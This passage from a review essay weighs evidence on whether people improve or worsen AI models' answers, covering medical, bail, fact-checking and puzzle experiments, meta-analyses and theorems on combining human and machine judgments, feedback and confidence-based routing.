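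These networks are long obsolete, so the accuracies are now of historical interest. Later researchers still required that the sources make mistakes on different cases and that their confidence help show which one is right.

### Combining people with language models

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced the Bayesian model with a much simpler one that runs in seconds and takes any number of sources. For a question with two options, the method treats each source's answer as positive or negative depending on the option chosen, multiplies it by the source's confidence and by a weight learned from other cases, and adds up the results.

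They tested it on a task in which neuroscientists and language models were given two versions of a published study's abstract and had to pick the real one. GPT-4 had altered the results in the other version, for instance by turning a decrease into an increase. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, and all were somewhat more accurate than the experts. Even so, adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models, and pairing a model with a human helped more than pairing it with another model. When the researchers used only the choices and ignored confidence, teams with a human no longer did reliably better than teams without one.

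On the noisiest pictures in the 2022 experiment, adding a person again improved every machine team, but here ignoring confidence did no harm. The networks gave high probabilities to nearly all their answers, so their confidence carried little information about which answers were right.

This is good evidence that a somewhat weaker person can improve a stronger model's answers, but weaker evidence about today's models. Yáñez and colleagues chose test items on which the gap between people and models was small, and left out the models that did best on the test, because people might have nothing to add to a far better model's answers. They also expect the benefit to shrink if language models keep improving.

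### Unequal information and unequal capability

Hemmer and colleagues give two reasons why people and models make different mistakes. One is unequal information, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient and the software has only the scan. The other is unequal capability, when the person and the model have the same information but process it differently. The researchers ran an experiment on each.

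In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimates and then gave final ones. The AI used each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Half the participants saw only these facts, and the rest also saw a photograph of the house.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
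| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the participants with photographs did significantly better than the AI. Their own estimates were much worse than the AI's on average, but they were wrong about different houses. Choosing the closer of the two estimates for every house would have cut the AI's error by $61,970, compared with $42,995 for participants without photographs. People with photographs achieved $27,860 of the possible $61,970 reduction, but lost a net $12,789 by making other estimates worse.

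The second experiment used pictures from the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Hemmer and colleagues trained one network in the usual way and another to do well on pictures that people find hard. They picked 15 pictures on which both networks had the same error rate, 26.7%. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time. With the ordinary network they were wrong 24.7% of the time, and with the specially trained one 14.6%. The difference arose because people corrected more of the specially trained network's errors. Working alone, they were right on 93% of the pictures it got wrong, compared with 24% for the ordinary network. They also kept 89% of those right answers after seeing its wrong one, compared with 58% for the ordinary network, perhaps because its mistakes were more obvious to them.

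A designer cannot count on a gain of that size, because the researchers chose pictures on which the two networks performed equally well. On the full test set, the specially trained network was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%. Training a model to complement people therefore lowered its accuracy by about seven points, and the human-AI team would have to make up that loss before it gained anything.

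### Do experts know something the algorithm does not?

Economists and statisticians use the term "private information" for what an expert knows that an algorithm does not. Comparing the expert's accuracy with the algorithm's cannot detect it, because an expert may have useful private information and still use the rest of the evidence badly.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of whether doctors use information that an algorithm lacks. The test pairs patients whose inputs to the algorithm are identical, then randomly swaps the doctors' decisions within pairs. If the doctors use no other information, the swapped decisions should be as accurate as the real ones. If the real decisions are clearly more accurate, the doctors must have noticed something that the algorithm's inputs leave out.

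They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard score, based on nine facts about each patient, helps decide who needs to be in hospital. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% turned out to need it, so their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught nearly as many serious cases (98% against 99%). Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would have made matters worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2, so the doctors did know something extra. They may have asked about blood-thinning medicine, which the score doesn't include.

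The result applies to any algorithm limited to those nine facts, but not to one that also reads the patient's notes, where the medicine may be recorded. The extra knowledge made a difference in only 44 of the 1,000 pairs, so the evidence that it exists is much stronger than the evidence that it often matters.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extended the idea to cases that are merely similar, by grouping together those that no model in a given class can usefully tell apart. If an expert's answers are still correlated with the truth within such a group, a simple formula based on those answers will predict better than any model in the class. The formula lowers mean squared error by at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's answers and the truth, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping.

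One of their tests compared eight leading algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a partly collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. All eight algorithms gave a positive result on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), and the radiologists could partly separate the true cases in this group from the false alarms. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, so using that radiologist's answers for all 148 instead of the algorithms' would have given one more correct diagnosis.

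*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) raises the general objection that knowing more may not lead to better decisions. Suppose an algorithm puts the chance of disease at 30% and a radiologist's reading raises it to 60%. If doctors treat above 50%, the reading changes the decision. But if a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed case, doctors should treat only above 83%, so the reading doesn't change the decision, even if it is well founded.

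Shah and colleagues tested this with five radiologists and five chest conditions, which gave 25 combinations. In all 25, when both kinds of error were weighted equally, the radiologist's opinion tended to have a higher estimated value for the decision in the cases where it added more information. When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily as missed diagnoses, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value for the decision in 18 of the 25. Tests like those of Alur and colleagues can therefore show that an expert has something to contribute, but a hospital also needs to know how serious each kind of error is before it can tell whether to consult the expert.

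### Judges who override a risk score

Private information is useful only if people can tell it apart from irrelevant detail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's 62 judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and went against the recommendation in 18% of cases.

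A judge may override the score only because they prefer to release more people, which would not be a mistake about risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to see which produced fewer missed court dates and new arrests. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of judges who released more defendants of the same kinds. Several other estimation methods gave similar results.

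Overriding the algorithm raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random, and 90% did worse than the algorithm would have, but the other 10% did better.

The better and weaker judges used the information in the score in much the same way and overrode it about equally often, but they differed in how they used everything else. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

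Supporters of combining see the better judges as proof that people can improve on an algorithm's decisions. But letting every judge override the score does more harm than good, and the better judges are hard to pick out in advance. A court would have to look at each judge's record, because the better judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement.

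### What no combining rule can guarantee

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show why it matters to know whether the person or the algorithm is better on each type of case. They consider combinations whose error rate on each type falls between the person's and the algorithm's. If one of the two is better on every type, no such combination can beat it. Even if each is better on some types, a combination may do no better than either alone. Suppose the person is wrong on 10% of one type and 30% of another, the algorithm is wrong on 30% of the first and 10% of the second, and both types are equally common. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an error rate of 20%, the same as either alone. Following the better one on each type four times in five gives 14%. The result does not apply to averaging price estimates, where an overestimate and an underestimate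 can cancel out and leave a smaller error than either.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that the natural rule of following whichever source is more confident can be less accurate than either source alone. This can happen even when both sources are well calibrated, meaning that when one of them says 80%, the answer is yes 80% of the time. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions and fixed rules that turn the two stated probabilities into an answer. Unless such a rule essentially always follows the same source, it is less accurate than the worse source on some possible set of cases.

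Two imaginary clinics show how this happens. Each has 100 patients, and a doctor and an AI each state the probability that a patient is ill.

| AI says | Doctor says | Patients | Ill at clinic A | Ill at clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Both sources are calibrated at both clinics, and each alone is right for 70 patients. Following the more confident source means diagnosing illness whenever the two disagree, which is right for 60 patients at clinic A and 80 at clinic B. The opposite rule, assuming the patient is well whenever they disagree, is right for 80 patients at clinic A and 60 at clinic B. The stated probabilities are the same at both clinics, so a clinic can tell which rule to use only from the outcomes of past disagreements.

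The theorem means that a rule fitted at one clinic may fail at another, even if both sources are as accurate and well calibrated as before. This is consistent with the successes of Steyvers and Yáñez and their colleagues, who fitted their rules to cases with known answers. Clinic A is a contrived example, and the theorem does not establish how often such patterns occur.

The theorem allows one safe exception. A calibrated source that is completely certain is never wrong, so a rule can always let it overrule the other. Meehl's broken leg example comes close, because a man who broke his leg this morning is almost sure to miss the cinema. In less clear-cut cases, a person and a model may well make different mistakes, but benefiting from this requires a record of which of them was right when they disagreed, and no such record exists yet for a new kind of case.

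## The case for automation: people often make a stronger model's answers worse

If no record shows whether to believe the person or the model when they disagree, it may be safer to leave every decision to whichever is right more often. On a growing number of tasks, that is the AI. Supporters of automation can accept that people sometimes notice what a model misses, as long as people do more harm than good overall when they overrule it.

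### What 106 experiments found

The main evidence is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people, the AI and the two together performed. These papers contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which produced 370 effect sizes. Each average in the table compares the team with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

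| Results included | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |

The overall figure of −0.23 is weaker evidence for automation than it looks, because in a third of the results the better source was the person. Teams did somewhat better on average than the AI alone (+0.30), although the interval just includes zero. The last two rows give stronger evidence, since involving a person made the results worse where the AI was better alone, while the team usually beat both where the person was better. In MIT Sloan's press release about the study, *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro drew the moderate conclusion that it can help to leave some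 tasks entirely to people and others entirely to AI.

In the experiment with bird pictures, people classified birds better than the AI, and the team beat both. The same design was used to test people on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was just as accurate as on the birds (73%), but people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI's answer. A simpler explanation may be that people mostly keep their own answers, which reduces accuracy much more when the AI is the better source.

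The losses were especially large for numerical estimates, at −0.81 across 24 effect sizes. This is surprising, given how much averaging two estimates can help. But the people in these experiments mostly adjusted their estimates by hand, so their poor results aren't evidence against combining estimates with a fixed rule, where the person doesn't make the final decision.

Combining people and AI worked significantly better, in the statistical sense, for creating content than for making decisions, though the average effect for creating content rests on only 34 effect sizes and may be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing or drawing mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each answered the whole question. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one of these, a model classified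 the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.

The search covered studies published from January 2020 to June 2023, so it ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Few experiments with language models qualified, partly because researchers studying generative AI tended to ask about users' attitudes or didn't measure the AI's performance alone. The yearly averages rose from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023, perhaps because researchers were designing better teams, or only because they were choosing different tasks. Berger and colleagues later found that most sessions were also short and offered no practice. Models have improved greatly since the search ended, so AI alone now does better than people alone on many more tasks. If the old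 pattern still holds, losses should have become more common, but we can't tell from the meta-analysis whether it does.

Average accuracy can also obscure the errors that matter most. In a report on an early version of the study, reproduced in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee argued that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions because of rare errors, and that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI makes 18 ordinary errors and two disastrous ones, each as harmful as 50 ordinary errors, while a team makes 30 ordinary errors. The AI is more accurate, but its errors do nearly four times as much harm (118 against 30). Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by their severity.

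The referee's argument supports keeping a person only if that person catches the disasters. Most of this literature can't be used to tell whether people would, because an experiment with a few dozen cases per participant will rarely include a disaster. People may also correct fewer of an AI's errors once they have seen its answer.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of how a person can waste good advice or even be harmed by it. The paper considers yes-or-no questions and divides the evidence into cues. In a physics problem, a cue might be a relevant principle or a resemblance to an earlier problem. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI has 16 cues and the person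 has 8 of them, the overlap is 0.5.

Each source adds up its cues to get a score for or against "yes". A source with more cues has a higher capability, τ, and is right more often. Its accuracy when working alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 50% for a source with no cues and 76% for a source with τ = 1.

The simplest way for the person to then combine the two scores is to multiply the AI's score by a number β, which represents trust, and add the result to their own. Someone with full trust (β = 1) adds the AI's score unchanged, and someone with half trust (β = 0.5) adds half of it. Adding the scores at full trust is correct if the two sources share no cues. If they share some, the person counts those cues twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. It is like hearing two friends praise a restaurant and not realising that both are repeating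 the same review.

A fully rational user would allow for the overlap and would never do worse on average than either source alone, since they could always ignore a source that added nothing. In this model, therefore, any loss comes from how the person uses the evidence. For someone who ignores overlap completely, Kong and colleagues derive two thresholds for the AI's capability, where H stands for the human and A for the AI:

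- assistance makes the person more accurate if τ_A > τ_H(β + 2λ − 2) / β
- the AI alone is more accurate than the team if τ_A > τ_H(2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

The region below the first threshold is impairment, where the person does best without the AI. The region between the two thresholds is complementarity, and the region above the second is automation, where the AI does best without the person. If the overlap is at most 1 − β/2, the first threshold is zero or less, so even a weak AI helps.

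For a person who is right 76% of the time (τ_H = 1), with full trust and an overlap of 0.5, the second threshold is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62. An AI at that threshold is right 82% of the time. The table gives both thresholds as accuracies for this case and three others.

| Overlap | Trust | AI helps the person if its accuracy is above | AI alone beats the team if its accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
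| 0.5 | Full | 50% | 82% |
| 0.5 | Half | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 | Full | 74% | 77% |
| 0.9 | Half | 71% | 77% |

At an overlap of 0.9, a fully trusting person and an AI do best as a team only if the AI's accuracy is between about 74% and 77%. A weaker AI mostly repeats what the person already knows, and the person mistakes the repetition for confirmation. A stronger AI already has nearly all of the person's evidence, so adding the person's input gives some of that evidence too much weight. Trusting the AI less protects the person from a weak, repetitive AI, but it also means a strong AI should take over sooner.

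The losses in these regions can be small. With full trust and an overlap of 0.9, the most harmful AI possible lowers this person's accuracy only from 76.0% to 75.1%, so double-counting at full trust can't explain large losses like those in some experiments. Its clearer effect is to limit the team's gains. If the AI is also right 76% of the time and the overlap is 0.5, the team reaches 79%, but this advantage shrinks as the overlap grows.

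Kong and colleagues also show that a more capable AI is not necessarily more complementary. If developers improve an AI by giving it more cues drawn at random from the same pool, the expected overlap stays the same, because it depends on how much of the pool the person already covers. The AI only gets closer to the second threshold. The researchers recommend training AIs to supply what people lack, which could make the team more accurate even if the AI itself got no better.

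### When people trust a strong model too little

To see which mistake people make, Kong and colleagues fitted their model to ChatBench, the dataset that Riedl and Weidmann used to separate skill with AI from skill alone. They kept 2,199 cases in which a person answered a question alone and then again with an AI that gave a definite answer. Overall, people were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with the AI. But GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time, while people using it were right 85% of the time. With the much weaker Llama model, the results for people using the AI and the AI alone were too close to distinguish (79.5% and 78.7%).

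The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so participants had little evidence to count twice. Their main mistake was trusting the AI too little, giving its information about 28% of the weight a rational user would have. When GPT-4o's answer differed from their own, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the person's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone.

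The same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points among people who used Llama. Kong and colleagues think this is because participants could read Llama's reasoning and reject bad arguments, which the rule could not do. So people contributed useful judgement when the model was weak. The rule also had an advantage that ordinary users lack, because the researchers had measured the AI's accuracy on each question by asking it up to 50 times.

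### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found both mistakes among professionals. This is the latest version of the MIT experiment that Autor and Manyika described. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each assessment, they had an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. No definitive test exists for most of the medical conditions, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

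By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its prediction with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists' predictions did contain useful additional information. Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the AI's predictions brought their assessments 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average.

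This happened because the predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but hurt when it was uncertain. A rational user would have lost nothing by seeing an uncertain prediction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, whereas a rational user would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

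Giving good advice too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because it still moves people in the right direction, only not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30%. The AI detects the same shadow and gives 40%, well above the rate among all patients. The radiologist takes this as a second warning and raises the estimate, although the AI has added only its own reading of a shadow the radiologist had already taken into account.

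Still, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. A hospital might therefore give it only to those who benefit, but neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicts who they are, according to the later analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy tended to gain more, so the hospital would have to test for that.

AI support did help radiologists in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a randomised crossover trial in which each radiologist assessed 100 cases twice, once with the support and once without. The support improved their accuracy and confidence, and the AI also did better with support from the radiologists. The trial included few radiologists, but it shows that the failure in the chest X-ray experiment does not extend to every tool and task in radiology.

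Reliance on AI can also change over time in everyday hospital work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year. Each radiologist also read nearly twice as many scans per month, with no change in patient mortality. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was reliable, or begun to check it less carefully.

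It is hard to tell from the study whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. After a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. The first diagnosis may have been a false alarm, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. The study also had no group of patients for whom the AI decided alone, so the results can't show whether it should.

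### Novices who did worse than their models

Amateurs using a strong model can do worse than the model alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult computer-based biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use several leading language models of mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

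Across all the tests, novices with models had about four times the odds of being right. After statistical adjustment, their accuracy was about 17%, compared with 5% for novices without models. On most of the tests, however, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who used models. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

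The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Better access to information may explain this gap just as well as human judgement does. Some participants found exam questions posted in full online, and participants could also use an AI research tool with internet access, whereas the models working alone answered without any back-and-forth.

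The comparison can also be unfair to the novices. Researchers can see afterwards which model did best on each test, but a novice with several models has to choose without knowing. A novice who handed the task to one of them would not necessarily have got the top score.

### Whether the AI's own score can be trusted

The case for automation depends on the AI being as accurate in use as it was in the experiment, but in some experiments the researchers only simulated an AI. They did so for 65 of the 370 effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, and in at least three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues used to test their theory. Such experiments can show how people respond to advice of a given quality, but the researchers chose the AI's accuracy, so it is not evidence that a real system would be as accurate.

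Even a real system usually gets a complete question and the relevant evidence from the researchers. At work, somebody has to notice that there is a question, decide what information to include and recognise when the answer makes no sense. The fact that an AI reads X-rays better than most radiologists does not show that it can do those things. Its accuracy may also fall when the patients or the equipment change, and if it decides every case alone, there may be nobody who can notice the drop.

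These are good reasons to test an AI where it will be used before letting it decide alone, but weaker reasons to give a person the final say on every case. If the AI maintains its accuracy in that test and people who can overrule it still make the final decisions less accurate, the objection no longer applies.

### When a person is worth the cost

Accuracy has to be weighed against the time a person spends on each case. Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a rule for delegating X-rays. After seeing the AI's prediction for a case, a hospital can accept it, send the case to a radiologist without the prediction, or send it to a radiologist with the prediction. It should choose the option with the lowest value of

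m × V + C

V is the expected harm from errors, measured in missed diagnoses, with each false alarm counting as some fraction of one. A missed diagnosis costs m in money, the radiologist's time costs C, and the AI's prediction is treated as free. A radiologist is therefore worth involving only if m × (V_AI − V_R) is greater than C, where V_AI is the expected harm without the radiologist and V_R is the expected harm with the radiologist.

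Suppose a reading costs $10, which is within the range the researchers paid, and involving a radiologist prevents one missed diagnosis in every 200 cases. The hospital then spends $2,000 per missed diagnosis prevented. That is cheap for a serious disease, so where radiologists add even a little accuracy, their cost is seldom a good reason to leave them out. But if they add no accuracy, under the rule they should be left out however harmful a missed diagnosis is, because they prevent none of that harm.

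Applied to the experiment, the rule assigns most patients either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. It seldom assigns them to a radiologist with the AI, the arrangement most hospitals would think of first. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this pairing would be far more common if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment. The case for automation therefore depends partly on errors in combining evidence, which training might reduce.

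A similar rule comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the fact-checking study in which Agarwal and colleagues found little benefit in showing people the AI's prediction when it was unsure. They first measured how often people classified a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. Under their rule, the AI should decide whenever accepting its estimate would be right more often than the people who see it. For example, if the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true and its probabilities are reliable, accepting that estimate is right 95% of the time. If people who see the estimate are right only 88% of the time, the AI should decide. If the estimate is 55% and people who see it are right 65% of the time, people should decide.

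With GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024, this division of labour was significantly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best design would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. So small a gain may not justify the cost of people's time. The researchers did not rerun the experiment with the newer model, so their estimate assumes that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The estimate also concerns untrained participants checking facts, so it provides little evidence about specialists who have information the model lacks.

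Some decisions need a person who can answer for them, however accurate the AI is. Most approved AI tools in radiology support a doctor rather than act alone. Where the law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is between that person's accuracy with and without AI. In the fact-checking study, people who had to decide every case were significantly more accurate when they saw the AI's predictions. Showing them one of three signals, like a traffic light, worked about as well as showing exact probabilities.

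Requiring a person to decide leads to more errors if the AI alone would make fewer. A society may reasonably accept those extra errors so that a defendant or patient can demand reasons from someone with the power to change the outcome. But that person does not always have to decide every case first. A hospital could take responsibility for an automated test and have a doctor review the results that patients or staff question. This would save time on routine cases, but it would miss any error that nobody questioned.

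## The case for better assistance: feedback, evidence and argument

The kind of help people get may explain why they make a stronger model's answers worse. In most experiments they see the AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation, and never find out whether it was right. Supporters of better assistance argue that hardly anyone could learn to use an adviser well under those conditions, so the poor results are weak evidence about what people could do with better help.

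### Outcome feedback

Outcome feedback means telling people the correct answer after each judgement. It is rare in this research. Berger and colleagues found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis gave it to any participants. None of the 10 compared people who got feedback with people who didn't.

Berger and colleagues could therefore only compare one set of studies with another. The table gives their estimates of how much better or worse teams did than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

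| Conditions | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Explanations were associated with clear losses when given without feedback and with gains when given with it. However, the interval for the gains includes zero, and that estimate comes from 24 effect sizes in at most 10 papers. The difference between the two conditions is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

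Explanations and feedback could plausibly work together. An explanation gives people something to notice about a case, such as the words that led a model to call a review fake. Feedback lets them learn which explanations tend to come with wrong answers. Without feedback, they cannot check this, and a fluent explanation may only make the advice more convincing.

But the comparison can't show that feedback caused the gains. The researchers who gave feedback also chose the task, the AI and the participants. If they picked tasks that people do better than the AI, their teams would have done well without feedback, because teams usually do well on such tasks. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each of the original meta-analysis's other study characteristics in turn, and the effect had the same direction in all 12 versions. Any one of those characteristics is therefore less likely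 to explain the result, but several together could, as could something nobody recorded. A proper test would randomly assign people to get feedback, explanations, both or neither, with the same AI and the same cases.

Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that had published the results of each trial. Participants learned to follow a better-performing AI over the session only when they had informative signals. Whether any of this carries over to language models is an open question, according to *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release about the study from the German science news service idw.

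Feedback is only possible when somebody knows the answer. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, and may never hear about patients who go elsewhere. Berger and colleagues accept that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning.

### Pay, feedback and cognitive surrender

One set of experiments did vary feedback, though not by itself. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied cognitive surrender, which is accepting an AI's answer without thinking the question through. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool to support their own reasoning. Shaw's explanation is that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" (quoted in Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

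Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

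In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the assistant answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those who could consult it answered 71.0% correctly on puzzles where it gave the right answer and 31.5% where it gave the wrong one. They consulted it on roughly half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

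It is less clear that the participants were unreasonable, since they had no reason to suspect that someone had rigged a well-known chatbot to fail. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. Their third experiment, with 450 participants, is more informative because it gave half of them a reason for suspicion. That half learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. The other half received neither feedback nor rewards. Everyone solved one of the seven puzzles without the assistant.

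| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected its wrong answer after asking | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Pay and feedback together doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice and slightly raised the rate at which they followed right advice. But accuracy rose most on the puzzle people attempted without the assistant, so much of the improvement probably came from trying harder. Even with pay and feedback, people were right much less often when the assistant gave a wrong answer than when they worked alone, where they were right 64.2% of the time. Across all the puzzles where they could consult the assistant, they were right 63.3% of the time, so access to it gave no overall benefit.

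The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of money. It is also a hard test for feedback, because the assistant failed at random. Participants could learn that the assistant was unreliable, but not that it was less reliable on particular types of puzzle, which is what someone working with a real model would want to know.

Financial incentives alone may do little to improve judgement. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told half of their 192 participants about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect on accuracy. However, the bonus was unusual, because participants had to question a chatbot so skilfully that the same model answered similar questions much more accurately when it imitated them. Nobody earned it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice, even when wrong, makes people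 less willing to admit ignorance, and that incentives for accuracy don't prevent this.

### Routing by confidence

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues is the clearest success for better assistance. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and the researchers compared their answers with those of carefully chosen expert-quality raters. The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as final, and used the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict as its confidence.

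Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict when this confidence was above 0.62 and gave the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. On those 280, a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This added about 30 correct answers and raised accuracy on the whole set by 1.6 percentage points.

| Who judges | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
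| One person, unassisted | 75.1% |
| Majority of people, unassisted | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted people on the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who see its evidence on the 280 | 91.3% |

The last row shows complementarity by the usual definition, on a task where the AI is much better than a typical person. This result depends on routing, since people who judged every sentence with the AI's help did better than people without help but worse than the AI alone.

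Jain and colleagues measured the gain on the same sentences they used to pick the threshold of 0.62, which tends to inflate it. The last two rows also rely on majority votes. People who saw the evidence were individually right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, while their majority was right on 84.5%. If one such person had judged each sentence, overall accuracy would have been about 89.8% based on the same figures, so much of the 3.6-point gain over the AI came from asking several people about each sentence.

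### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues ran ten parallel experiments to find out which kind of assistance worked best on the difficult sentences. Each experiment had different participants, about 72 in each. One group worked without assistance, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, from search results alone to the whole analysis with its verdict and confidence.

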